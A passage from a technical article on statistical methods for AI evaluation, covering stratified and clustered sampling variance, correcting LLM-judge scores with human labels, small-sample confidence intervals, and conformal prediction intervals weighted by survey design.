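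This requires every pair to have a nonzero chance of selection. A sample that takes every fifth question from a list in fixed order doesn't meet this requirement, because two neighbors never appear together, so its variance can't be estimated without bias from the sample alone. In other designs, the joint probabilities are nonzero but take a lot of computation. Skalnes and Oberst note that this is true of conditional Poisson sampling, for which statisticians have developed approximations.

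Under Poisson sampling, πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for any two different units, so the terms involving such pairs vanish and the variance is (1/N²) · Σ yᵢ²(1−πᵢ)/πᵢ. Part of this variance comes from the random sample size. The Hájek estimator's variance is given approximately by the same formula with yᵢ minus the mean in place of yᵢ, which removes most of that part.

Stratified sampling gives a much simpler expression. For strata of size N_h with n_h labels each,

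Var(θ̂) = Σ (N_h/N)² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · S_h²/n_h,

where S_h² is the variance of the outcomes within the stratum, which the evaluator estimates from the graded answers. In the example the two strata contribute as follows.

| Stratum | (N_h/N)² | 1 − n_h/N_h | S_h²/n_h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.00242 | 0.000048 |
| Easy | 0.64 | 0.875 | 0.00091 | 0.000509 |

The total variance is 0.000558. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.024, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 85%. The easy questions account for over 90% of the variance because there are so many of them, even though the model's results vary less on them. If the only goal had been to estimate the overall mean, Neyman's allocation rule would have assigned about 142 of the 200 labels to the easy questions.

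The factor 1 − n_h/N_h is the finite-population correction. Grading half of the hard questions halves their contribution to the variance, and grading all of them would remove it. This correction applies to claims about these 1,000 questions. For claims about a larger pool from which the 1,000 were randomly drawn, *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval that in effect adds S²/N to the variance, where S² is the variance of the outcomes in the whole set of 1,000. The margin in the example then grows from 4.6 points to 5.3, and grading all 1,000 questions would still leave a margin of 2.5 points.

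### Effective sample size and clusters

Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, gave a quick way to see what unequal weights cost. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 100 weights of 2 and 100 weights of 8, this is 1,000²/6,800, or about 147 out of 200 labels.

Kish's formula overstates the design effect in this example. A simple random sample of 200 questions would have a variance of about 0.00064, so the actual design effect is 0.000558/0.00064 = 0.87, and a simple random sample would need about 223 labels to be as precise as the stratified sample of 200. Kish's formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights, so that unequal weights only add noise. Here the model's accuracy differs by 50 points between the strata, and fixing the number of questions from each removes a large source of error. Kish's formula is useful for planning, before any answers are graded,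 but the margin of error should come from the variance formula.

Clusters usually cost more than weights. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. If the evaluator samples whole passages with m questions each, the design effect is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two questions on the same passage. With 40 passages of 5 questions and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 answers are then worth about 91 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the passages is too narrow by a third. The usual remedy is to add up the weighted outcomes for each passage and calculate the variance from the 40 totals.

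Shared passages don't cause this problem if the evaluator draws individual questions at random from the full list. Every pair of questions then has the same chance of both being drawn, whether or not they share a passage, so the ordinary formula holds for a claim about that list.

The same problem arises when each person rates several answers. Suppose 20 people rate 20 answers each, and ρ is 0.1 because some people are stricter than others. For a claim about what such people think in general, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 ratings are about as precise as 138 independent ones. More ratings from the same 20 people can't raise that number above 20/0.1 = 200, whereas one rating from each of 400 people would give the full 400.

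### Adding cheap predictions

Write fᵢ for the judge's score, which the company has for every conversation. The difference estimator takes the average score over the whole subgroup and corrects it with the weighted errors in the sample:

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ (all units) + (1/N) · Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) (sampled units).

Suppose the judge's scores average 4.40 over all 2,000 Portuguese conversations. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge's scores average 4.35, which is 0.25 higher than the experts' average of 4.10. Subtracting 0.25 from 4.40 gives a corrected estimate of 4.15.

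The first term is a known constant, so all the uncertainty comes from the errors yᵢ − fᵢ. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the experts' grades and 0.4 for the judge's errors, the margin of error falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Without the judge, the company would need about 350 graded answers to get the same precision. The judge can be biased in any way, provided its scores don't depend on which conversations the evaluator drew.

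Machine-learning researchers know this method as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) showed that the method's formula for a mean is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The standard software for prediction-powered inference is model-based, so it leaves out the finite-population correction. This omission hardly matters when the evaluator labels 400 of 20,000 units, but it makes the standard error at least 40% too large when the evaluator labels 100 of 200 hard questions.

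The original version also assumes equal selection probabilities, so an uneven sample needs the weighted form above. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies a weighted form to surveys of people. A model predicts the answers of everyone in a large file of background characteristics, and the weighted survey responses correct the average of those predictions.

*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) warns that when predictions are poor, the difference estimator can have a larger error than an estimate without predictions. For example, if a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' grades, its errors have a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with 0.8 for the grades themselves. The company would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

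The regression version handles this by multiplying the judge's scores by a factor λ. When λ is 1, it gives the difference estimator, and when λ is 0, the judge's scores have no effect. The best value under simple random sampling is the slope from a regression of grades on scores, which is 1/3 for this judge and reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.69. Survey statisticians call this the generalized regression estimator, and Mozer shows that it matches PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference. Estimating λ from the same graded sample slightly biases the estimate, as *A method to find an efficient and robust sampling strategy* (2020) explains.

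*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a formula for what the judge is worth after this tuning. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades, each human label counts as

1 / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

labels. The bad judge above, with r = 0.5, turns 100 labels into 131. The paper considers a judge worthwhile when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Its software, a Python package called evalstats, reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels.

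The correction is still needed when a judge agrees well with humans. In the paper's simulations of five-point ratings, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when the agreement score was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge's scores can track human grades closely and still be slightly biased toward one of two systems, and their low noise makes that bias look statistically significant.

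A subgroup's score has to be corrected using that subgroup's own labels. Suppose the judge overrates Portuguese answers by 0.5 and all others by 0.1. If a tenth of the conversations are in Portuguese, the average error is 0.14. Subtracting 0.14 from every score leaves the Portuguese score 0.36 too high and the others 0.04 too low, so the gap between them is wrong by 0.4. Mozer derived this bias for experiments comparing treated and untreated groups, and noted that collecting more labels does not reduce it.

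Kawano and colleagues therefore correct each subgroup separately and share only λ across subgroups. If the shared λ suits a subgroup poorly, that subgroup's estimate becomes less precise but gains no comparable bias. They then smooth the estimates across subgroups, which helps where labels are scarce. They credit Emmenegger and colleagues (2026) with introducing the regression version to subgroup evaluation.

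### Choosing questions while grading

Evaluators can also use predictions to choose which questions to grade. Wu and colleagues combine both uses. Their method picks one ungraded question at a time, updates its predictor after every answer, and corrects for the changing selection probabilities. It spreads half of the selection probability evenly over the remaining questions and gives the other half mostly to questions where the predictor is unsure. The estimate is unbiased at every sample size.

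They tested it on language-model results from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test of 12,032 questions, and from a collection of five benchmarks with 9,574 questions. For each collection, they took about 2,200 models that had not been used to train the predictor and estimated each model's accuracy at ten sample sizes, ranging from 2.5% to 25% of the questions, with 100 repetitions. Coverage was close to 95%. The method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling and ordinary prediction-powered inference at all ten sample sizes in both collections. The next-best method, Prediction-Powered Active Testing, did better at one sample size in the first collection and two in the second.

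The improvement over uniform sampling is less impressive than it sounds, because the uniform baseline has inflated variance. It selects each question independently at random, so the sample size varies, and the plain Horvitz-Thompson estimator doesn't adjust for this. For a model with accuracy θ, the baseline's variance is 1/(1 − θ) times that of a simple random sample, or five times as large at 80% accuracy. The improvement over prediction-powered inference is better evidence for the method, since the predictions remove much of that extra variance.

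Most of the advantage came from updating the predictor. When Wu and colleagues kept it fixed at its starting point, the method no longer outperformed either prediction-based alternative on the language-model data. On three other datasets, covering malware, HIV drug screening and a Pew survey, updating made the predictions worse, and the method did worse than ordinary prediction-powered inference. On the HIV and Pew data, it did worse than even the weak uniform baseline. An evaluator with a good record of earlier models' answers to the same questions has reason to try the method, but one without such a record may do better with a fixed judge and a stratified sample.

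It also failed badly on a rare outcome, credit-card fraud. Of 142,404 transactions, 223 were fraudulent, and the predictor gave 39 of those less than a 1% chance of fraud. With about 3,560 labels, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. Most samples contain few or none of those 39 frauds, which makes both the estimated rate and its estimated standard error too low.

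### Small subgroups and scores near 0 or 100%

Simple random samples have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The normal interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is reliable only if the estimate follows a bell curve and the standard error is about right. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a topic is 95% and the evaluator grades 20 answers. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In that case, the estimate is 100% and the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is a single point that excludes the true accuracy. The interval's coverage therefore can't exceed 64%.

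*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* measured how often various 95% intervals contain the true share of correct answers. The simulations used true shares from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 samples for each combination of share and sample size. All the samples were unweighted. The table gives average coverage in percent.

| Interval | 15 labels | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
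| Normal | 69.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| t | 72.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Bootstrap | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Wilson | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Jeffreys | 96.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.1 |

The t interval replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger constant, but it still has zero width when the standard error is zero. The bootstrap resamples the graded answers and measures how much the resampled means vary. If all the graded answers are correct, the resampled means are identical, so this interval also has zero width. In the worst setting, the normal, t and bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 16.6% of the time.

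The Wilson interval contains every candidate accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p itself. It therefore keeps a sensible width even after a perfect score, running from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and takes its limits from a Beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, where x is the number of correct answers. In their worst settings, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy 90.8% of the time and the Jeffreys interval 89.0%. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, contained it at least 95% of the time in every setting but was about 10% wider than Wilson's.

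The gap was smaller on subsets of real benchmark results, where coverage at 15 labels was 85.5% for the bootstrap and 96.1% for Wilson. Coverage is much less of a problem for grades on a five-point scale, where the t interval covered 94.5% even with 15 labels. The company can use a t interval for its mean grade, but not for the share of answers that contain a dangerous error.

None of these intervals accepts weights, because they need a count of correct answers out of a number of independent trials. Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed a way around this in 1998. Their method converts the weighted estimate into an equivalent count:

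n* = θ̂(1 − θ̂) / Var(θ̂) and x* = n* · θ̂.

The Clopper-Pearson formula then uses x* and n* in place of the actual count and sample size. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters x* and n* − x* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters x* + 1 and n* − x*. When the sample has few clusters, the variance estimate is itself unreliable, so a further factor shrinks n*. With 200 answers from 10 clusters in a single stratum, this factor reduces n* by about 24%.

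For the 1,000 questions, n* is 0.16/0.000558 = 287. Statisticians commonly cap n* at the actual number of labels, here 200, so x* is 160 and the interval runs from 74% to 85%, almost the same as the normal interval. The adjustment matters more for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%.

Suppose the evaluator had graded only 10 hard and 10 easy questions and found all 20 answers correct. The estimated variance would then be zero, and n* would be 0/0, which is undefined. The evaluator can use Kish's effective sample size, 14.7, instead. This gives a lower limit of 78%, compared with 83% from an unweighted exact interval.

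Even that limit is slightly too high in the worst case. A model that answers every hard question and 72% of the easy ones correctly has a true accuracy of 77.6%, which is below the limit, yet it gets a perfect score on such a sample 3.7% of the time, more than the 2.5% the interval allows. To find a floor that holds whatever the model's accuracy in each stratum, the evaluator can look for the lowest overall accuracy at which a perfect score still has a 2.5% chance. This occurs when the model gets every hard question and 69% of the easy ones right, so 20 correct answers out of 20 certify a floor of about 75%.

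## Setting prediction intervals with survey weights

An uneven calibration sample distorts the threshold and therefore the width of every prediction interval. In the company's case, oversampling the doubtful conversations raised the threshold from the correct 1.5 points to 2.4, and undersampling them lowered it to 0.93.

Both errors show up in real data. Wieczorek sampled California schools and predicted their academic scores with a linear regression. When the sampling favored schools that the regression fitted badly, 80% intervals covered about 87.5% of all schools. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, produced the opposite error with 1,503 measurements of noise from sections of aircraft wing. Their 90% intervals covered 90.2% of new measurements with the same mix of conditions as the calibration sample, but only 82.2% when the researchers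 changed the mix.

### The weighted threshold

The remedy is to count each calibration score by its survey weight. Write Vᵢ for the calibration scores, wᵢ for their weights and W for the sum of those weights. Write w for the weight of the ungraded unit, meaning the weight it would have had if the evaluator had sampled it. The threshold is the smallest score t for which

(sum of wᵢ over calibration units with Vᵢ ≤ t) ≥ (1 − α)(W + w).

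If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule, which counts up to (1 − α)(n + 1) scores. The w on the right-hand side takes the place of the "+1".

Wieczorek's toy example has four scores (1, 2, 3 and 4) with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a target of 75%. The ungraded unit has a weight of 3. The calculation treats its score as infinitely large because the score is unknown.

| Score | Weight | Running share, calibration units only | Running share with the ungraded unit |
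|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 3 | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 77% |
| ∞ | 3 | | 100% |

An ordinary weighted percentile, which uses only the third column, passes 75% at a score of 3. With the ungraded unit included, the running share doesn't reach 75% until a score of 4, so the threshold is 4.

### Why the weights restore the guarantee

The weighted quantile lemma of Tibshirani and colleagues covers calibration units drawn independently from one distribution and a new unit drawn from another. Each unit's weight must be proportional to its likelihood ratio, which is its likelihood under the second distribution divided by its likelihood under the first. The new unit's score is then at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The lemma also requires covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs may differ between the two distributions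 but the outcome must depend on the inputs in the same way.

Wieczorek showed that a survey can meet these conditions by construction if the unit's identity is treated as the input. The first distribution is then the sampling design, which picks unit j with a known probability on each draw. The second is a uniform draw from the finite population, because the evaluator wants coverage averaged over all units. The outcome depends on the unit's identity in the same way in both cases, since each unit has one fixed grade. The likelihood ratio, 1/N divided by the draw probability, is proportional to the survey weight. Any constant factor in the weights cancels from the threshold formula.

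The proof is short enough to give in full. Suppose the evaluator makes n independent draws, picking unit j with probability pⱼ each time, and then draws one test unit uniformly from the population. Put all n + 1 units in a bag and forget which one was the test unit. If it was unit i, then the design produced all the others, and the probability of this is proportional to

(1/N) × (product of pⱼ over the other units in the bag) = (product of pⱼ over the whole bag) / (N·pᵢ).

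Only the factor 1/pᵢ differs between candidates, so the chance that unit i was the test unit is its weight divided by the total weight of the bag. The test unit's score is in effect a random draw from the bag with these probabilities, so it falls at or below the bag's weighted 90% point with probability at least 90%. Replacing the unknown test score with infinity cannot lower that point, so the guarantee still holds.

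*svylearn* (2026), a software package for survey data, implements the weighted threshold but warns that inclusion weights alone don't establish the covariate-shift conditions. This warning is consistent with the proof, which uses the independence of the draws as well as the weights. A column of weights in a data file doesn't show how the draws were made, so the package measures coverage on a separate probability sample and reports it as an empirical result.

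### When the interval becomes infinite

The calibration weights add up to W, so the threshold formula has a finite solution only if W is at least (1 − α)(W + w). Rearranging gives

w / (W + w) ≤ α.

If the ungraded unit's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the interval covers the whole scale. In the toy case, a weight of 3 gives a share of 3/13, or 23%, which is within the 25% allowed. A weight of 4 would give a share of 4/14, or 29%, so the threshold would be infinite.

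A finite 90% interval requires the ungraded unit to weigh at most a ninth of the calibration sample's total weight, and a finite 95% interval requires at most a nineteenth. With equal weights, this is the earlier rule that 95% coverage needs at least 19 labels. Unequal weights can require many more. Suppose the experts have graded 15 doubtful conversations with a weight of 20 each and 5 confident ones with a weight of 80 each, for a total of 700. Nine labels would be enough for a finite 90% interval if the weights were equal. But each ungraded confident conversation weighs 80, which is more than a ninth of 700 (about 78), so even with 20 labels its interval covers the whole scale from 1 to 5.

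Heavily weighted units in the calibration sample cause a related problem. If one graded unit holds more than a share α of the total weight, the threshold can't fall below that unit's score, because the other units together hold less than 1 − α. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026), which uses weights of this kind for medical follow-up data, reports that extreme weights can make intervals very wide or trivial, especially at high coverage targets. Capping the weights helps narrow the intervals but can bias the coverage. Choosing inclusion probabilities that prevent extreme weights is safer.

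Without weights, conformal intervals exceed their target coverage by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that no comparable limit holds for arbitrary weights, because the running share of the weight can jump by as much as the heaviest unit's share. A unit holding 8% of the weight could lift the coverage of a 90% interval to nearly 98%. The guarantee of at least 90% would still hold, but the interval would be wider than necessary.

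### The weight of an ungraded unit

The formula requires the weight of the unit the evaluator wants to predict, which is a unit the evaluator never sampled. A benchmark owner or a company with its own logs can look up that weight if the software stored an inclusion probability for every unit on the list. Someone who downloads a public survey file usually can't, because the file contains weights only for the people who took part.

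Wieczorek suggests several ways around this. The survey organization could publish approximate inclusion probabilities for broad categories of people, which protects privacy better than a full list, or publish only the largest weight in the population. Using that weight for every prediction is always safe, since a larger w can only raise the threshold, but it may make the intervals much wider. In the toy case, the largest weight in the sample is 4, which already makes the interval infinite. A user could also borrow the weight of a similar person in the sample, or try a range of plausible weights and report how much the interval changes.

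Because w enters the formula, two ungraded units with the same predicted grade can get intervals of different widths. Suppose the company makes 400 independent draws in which a doubtful conversation is four times as likely to be drawn as a confident one, and the sample happens to split evenly between the two. The weights are again 80 and 20. Ignoring sampling noise, the threshold is 1.55 for an ungraded confident conversation and 1.51 for a doubtful one. The doubtful conversation gets a slightly narrower interval even though the judge's errors are three times as spread out on doubtful conversations. The weights correct the mix of the calibration sample but don't adapt the interval to how hard a particular answer is to predict.

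### Which designs have a proof

The argument with the bag depends on how the evaluator draws the sample, so the guarantee has to be established design by design.

| How the evaluator draws | Threshold | Exact guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | Ordinary | Yes |
| Independent unequal draws, with replacement | Weights 1/π | Yes |
| Poisson sampling | Weights 1/π − 1 | Yes, for ungraded units |
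| Most other unequal draws without replacement | Weights 1/π | No, but close in simulations |
| Stratified sampling | Separate in each stratum | Yes, if the draws within each stratum qualify |
| Clusters drawn with equal probability | One random unit per cluster | Yes, for a unit from a new cluster |
| Clusters drawn with unequal probability | No established method | No |

If the evaluator draws without replacement, the draws are no longer independent, and the proof above doesn't apply as it stands. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, drawing with and without replacement are nearly the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a bound of n(n + 1)/(2N) on the difference in coverage for equal-probability draws. For 30 labels from 20,000 conversations, this is 2.3 percentage points. For 400 labels it is over 400 points, so the bound is uninformative, although the real difference may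 be small.

For Poisson sampling, the bag argument carries over with one change. Suppose the evaluator flips a coin for each unit, grades the selected units and then picks a test unit at random from the ungraded ones. If the test unit was i, the coin for i came up "no" and the coins for all the other units in the bag came up "yes". Compared with a bag of all "yes" results, this replaces the factor πᵢ with 1 − πᵢ. The chance that unit i was the test unit is therefore proportional to

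(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ = 1/πᵢ − 1,

and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Using these weights for both the calibration units and the ungraded unit gives an exact guarantee, averaged over samples and over the ungraded units, which are the only ones that need a prediction. The nonconformity scores must come from a prediction rule fixed in advance, such as the judge's own score. The same weights work for conditional Poisson sampling if π stands for the probability of the adjusted coin, because discarding samples of the wrong size doesn't change the relative chances of the others.

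The new weight is the survey weight minus 1, which is the number of unsampled units that a sampled unit represents. A sampled unit with a survey weight of 8 stands for itself and seven others still to be predicted. Subtracting 1 hardly matters when the evaluator grades one unit in 20 or one in 80. It matters more in the set of 1,000 questions, where the inclusion probabilities are 0.5 for the 200 hard questions and 0.125 for the 800 easy ones. If the evaluator selects each question independently with these probabilities, about 100 hard and 700 easy questions remain ungraded. A threshold that covers every easy question and half of the hard ones covers 90% of the full set but 94% of the ungraded questions. If all the misses are instead among the easy questions, a threshold that covers 90% of the full set covers 89% of the ungraded questions.

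The bag argument fails under stratified sampling. Suppose an evaluator draws exactly 100 hard and 100 easy questions, plus one test question. If the bag holds 101 hard questions, the test question must be hard. It is equally likely to be any of those 101 and can't be one of the easy ones, so weights of 1/π would give the wrong probabilities. Within a stratum, a simple random sample is exchangeable, so the ordinary rule works. Calibrating each stratum separately therefore gives an exact guarantee in every stratum, and so for the whole population, but leaves fewer labels for setting each threshold. A single weighted threshold for all strata estimates the right population value and should be close to it in large samples, but it doesn't carry the exact guarantee.

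Clustered samples need a special method because units in the same cluster tend to have similar errors. For clusters drawn with equal probability, Wieczorek adapts an approach by Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas. The evaluator keeps one randomly chosen unit from each sampled cluster and applies the ordinary rule to those units. With 40 reading passages of 5 questions each, this leaves 40 scores out of 200, and the 90% threshold is the 37th smallest. Repeating the random choice many times and combining the results uses more of the data but lowers the proven coverage to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. In practice, actual coverage usually stays near 90%. The guarantee applies to a question drawn at random from a new, randomly chosen passage. If some passages have 2 questions and others have 10, each question from a 2-question passage therefore counts more than it would in a uniform draw over all questions.

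The closest theory for large national surveys comes from Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*. They cover a realistic design, in which people are drawn without replacement and with unequal probabilities within strata, and they predict current cholesterol levels in the United States from an earlier round of a health survey. In the proof, they treat the draws as if they were made with replacement, reasoning that each stratum is far larger than its sample. They also treat people's measurements as independent random draws within each demographic group, which rules out similarity between neighbors, so the guarantee depends on a model of the population as well as on the sampling. Coverage is at least the target minus error terms, which arise partly because the weights are estimated and which shrink as the samples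 grow.

### Tests on schools and medical records

Wieczorek tested the methods on a finite population of 6,153 California schools for which every outcome was known. Each test used 1,000 samples drawn without replacement, with about 200 schools for calibration. The outcome was a school's academic score in all cases but one, which used enrollment. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for average coverage, in percent, at a target of 80%. Both columns include the "+1" correction or its weighted counterpart.

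| Sampling | What the interval predicts | Ignoring the design | Using the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to enrollment | Academic score | 75.9–76.7 | 80.3–81.1 |
| Proportional to enrollment | Enrollment | 93.4–93.7 | 79.6–80.2 |
| Favoring badly fitted schools | Academic score, from a regression | 87.4–87.6 | 79.8–80.2 |
| Stratified by school type | Academic score | 77.5–78.3 | 80.0–80.8 |
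| 24 whole school districts | Academic score | 79.1–81.1 | 79.9–81.7 |

The second row is the extreme case of informative sampling, because the outcome itself determines the chance of selection. Without weights, the sample contains far too many large schools and the range is much too wide. In the first row, ignoring the weights left coverage about four points below 80%, so larger schools' scores must be distributed somewhat differently. Wieczorek calls this row uninformative, but coverage would have stayed at 80% if selection were unrelated to the scores. An evaluator who believes that the sampling is harmless should therefore still use the weights.

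The third row is closest to an AI evaluation that oversamples answers whose judge scores are uncertain. Weighting the threshold brought coverage down to 80% and shortened the average interval from about 215 points to 180. Weighting the regression alone left coverage at about 87.5%. Weighting both shortened the average interval only slightly more, to about 176 points. The judge can therefore remain an unweighted black box, as long as the threshold is weighted correctly. This kind of sampling would have smaller effects in practice, because Wieczorek set the selection probabilities using each school's actual error, which an evaluator doesn't know before grading.

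Wieczorek's tables also have a second column of results headed "90%", in both the preprint and the version published by Statistics Canada, but its values are near 95% and almost certainly belong to a 95% target. With 200 equally weighted scores, the ordinary rule gives an expected coverage of 181/201 (90.0%) for a 90% target and 191/201 (95.0%) for a 95% target. The simulated coverage for simple random sampling was 94.9% to 95.3%. A reader who trusted the heading would conclude that the method overshoots its target by five points, when it actually meets the target.

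The simulations sampled only 200 calibration schools out of 6,153, or about 3% of the population. They support using 1/π weights for a large log of conversations, but they provide little evidence about a benchmark subgroup in which the evaluator grades half of the items, because the difference between graded and ungraded units matters there.

Wieczorek also analyzed the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, the US health survey that earlier conformal papers had treated as exchangeable. A regression predicted how much health care each person used in 2015, counting visits, hospital nights and days of home care. The training and calibration sets had around 10,000 people each, and the test set had 1,659. Over 100 random splits, the 80% intervals covered about 83.7% of people when the analysis ignored the design and 83.0% when it used design-based splits and weights. Accounting for the design also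 shortened the average interval from about 29 units of care to 27.5. The 99% intervals, whose threshold depends on a few people with very high use, shortened from about 254 units to 207.

Weighting thus changed little at ordinary targets, and coverage stayed above 80% with or without it. The comparison is rough. The test set consisted of people from the third sampling area in each stratum, and many strata had no third area, so it may not have represented the country. The threshold calculation also ignored clusters and strata, because no conformal method exists for strata with only one or two sampled clusters. The example shows that the survey design can affect the intervals in real data, but the evidence that the weights give the right coverage comes from the school simulations.

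### How much one sample's coverage can vary

The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, and weights also affect how far realised coverage strays from that average. In the wing-noise experiment, the correct weights restored average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues traced this to a smaller effective sample size. When they used the ordinary method with only the number of calibration points given by Kish's formula, the spread was almost the same.

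Kish's formula for effective sample size doesn't always predict well how much realised coverage will vary. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three cases with the same effective sample size and a 90% target. With n labels, the variance of realised coverage is approximately 0.246/n when the heavy weights fall on large scores, 0.206/n when they are unrelated to the scores, and 0.114/n when they fall on small scores. At n = 400, the standard deviations are 2.5, 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points.

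When the evaluator oversamples units that are hard to predict, the heavy weights fall on small scores. Suppose the company makes 400 independent draws under each of its two uneven designs, which split them, on average, 200 to 200 and 380 to 20 between confident and doubtful conversations. Kish's formula gives effective sample sizes of 294 and 271, which suggests that the designs are almost equally good and that both are worse than simple random sampling. But the standard deviation of realised coverage is about 1.1 points for the first design and 2.9 for the second, compared with 1.5 for simple random sampling. The designs differ because the correct threshold of 1.5 lies above every error on a confident conversation, so only the doubtful conversations help to locate it, and the first design has about 200 of them while the second has about 20.

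Oversampling doubtful answers is therefore a good idea for prediction intervals, as long as the evaluator weights the threshold. The weighted threshold is more stable than one from a simple random sample of the same size.

### Alternatives from official statistics

Statisticians at national statistical offices have developed another way to assess individual predictions. In *Design-based predictive inference*, Li-Chun Zhang presents joint work with Luis Sanguiao-Sande and Danhyang Lee that estimates the size of the prediction errors among units left out of the sample. For example, from a population with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, we can draw two values at random and use their mean to predict each of the other two. The average squared error ranges from 1.25 to 11.25 over the six possible samples, with a mean of 7. That mean depends only on the four fixed values and the sampling design, so calculating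 it doesn't require a model of the data.

To estimate such an error from one sample, the evaluator randomly splits the graded units into a training part and a test part and fits the predictor on the training part. Given the training part, each remaining unit has a known probability π₂ of landing in the test part. Summing the squared errors of the test units with weights 1/π₂ − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the total squared error among the ungraded units. These weights have the same form as those for Poisson sampling above because they too represent only the units still to be predicted. The method then averages over many random splits so that the result doesn't depend on any single split.

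Zhang simulated 200 populations of 2,000 units and drew Poisson samples of about 200 units, with selection probabilities that depended on the outcome. When these probabilities were most unequal, the true mean squared error of a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) was 10.9. The design-based estimate averaged 10.4, while ordinary cross-validation, which ignores the weights, gave 8.3, about a quarter too low.

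Zhang, in *Discussion of invited talks in Session 3*, sketches how to extend this to intervals. The evaluator estimates the distribution of errors outside the training part and uses it to predict what share of the ungraded units a given interval will cover. This method needs only the known probabilities π₂, so it suits designs for which the conformal proof fails. But it gives only an estimate of coverage, which has sampling error. If the evaluator widens the interval until the estimate reaches 90%, the true coverage will be above 90% for some samples and below it for others. Zhang also warns that split-conformal intervals are biased under sampling without replacement. For simple random sampling, the rank proof rules out undercoverage of ungraded units, so the warning matters mainly for unequal designs.

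Deliu and Liseo (2024), in *Conformal inference for uncertainty quantification in official statistics*, consider keeping the conformal step but taking the randomness from a model of the outcomes. A good model then gives short intervals, and the conformal step protects coverage if the model is wrong. In simple random samples of 200 from the same data on California schools, 80% split-conformal intervals averaged about 350 points in length with the weakest of three models and 150 with the best. They also suggest combining the conformal step with Bayesian models, so that a badly chosen prior would lengthen the intervals without reducing coverage.

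This protection still requires exchangeable scores. Deliu and Liseo name complex sampling designs as an open challenge, and their simulations used only equal sampling probabilities. A model-based analysis can leave out the weights if selection is unrelated to the prediction errors. That assumption would be hard for the company to defend, because it favors conversations where the judge is uncertain, expecting larger errors in them.

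Another approach skips the conformal step and estimates the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each kind of unit. Zou, Matabuena and Kosorok (2025), in *Distributional Random Forests for Complex Survey Designs*, do this with a random forest that uses the survey weights and resamples the data according to the survey design. The method can produce ranges for several outcomes at once, such as two blood tests for diabetes. They prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the sample and the population grow, which is weaker than a coverage guarantee for 200 labels. Zou and colleagues also state that design-based conformal calibration requires a predictor that accounts for the design. The proof for independent draws does not require this, and in the school simulations an unweighted regression with a weighted threshold covered the intended 80% of schools.

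## Setting a separate threshold for each subgroup

A weighted threshold gives the right coverage for the whole population, but coverage can still fall short in a subgroup. In the company's case, the judge's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 point for confident conversations and from 0 to 3 for doubtful ones, and the correct overall threshold is 1.5. Suppose the judge is doubtful more often in Portuguese, with 1,200 confident and 800 doubtful conversations out of 2,000. The threshold of 1.5 then covers only 1,600 of the Portuguese conversations (80%), compared with 16,400 of the other 18,000 (91%).

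Separate thresholds fix this. Portuguese conversations need a threshold of 2.25, which covers all 1,200 confident conversations and 600 of the 800 doubtful ones. Non-Portuguese conversations need only 1.31.

### Calibrating group by group

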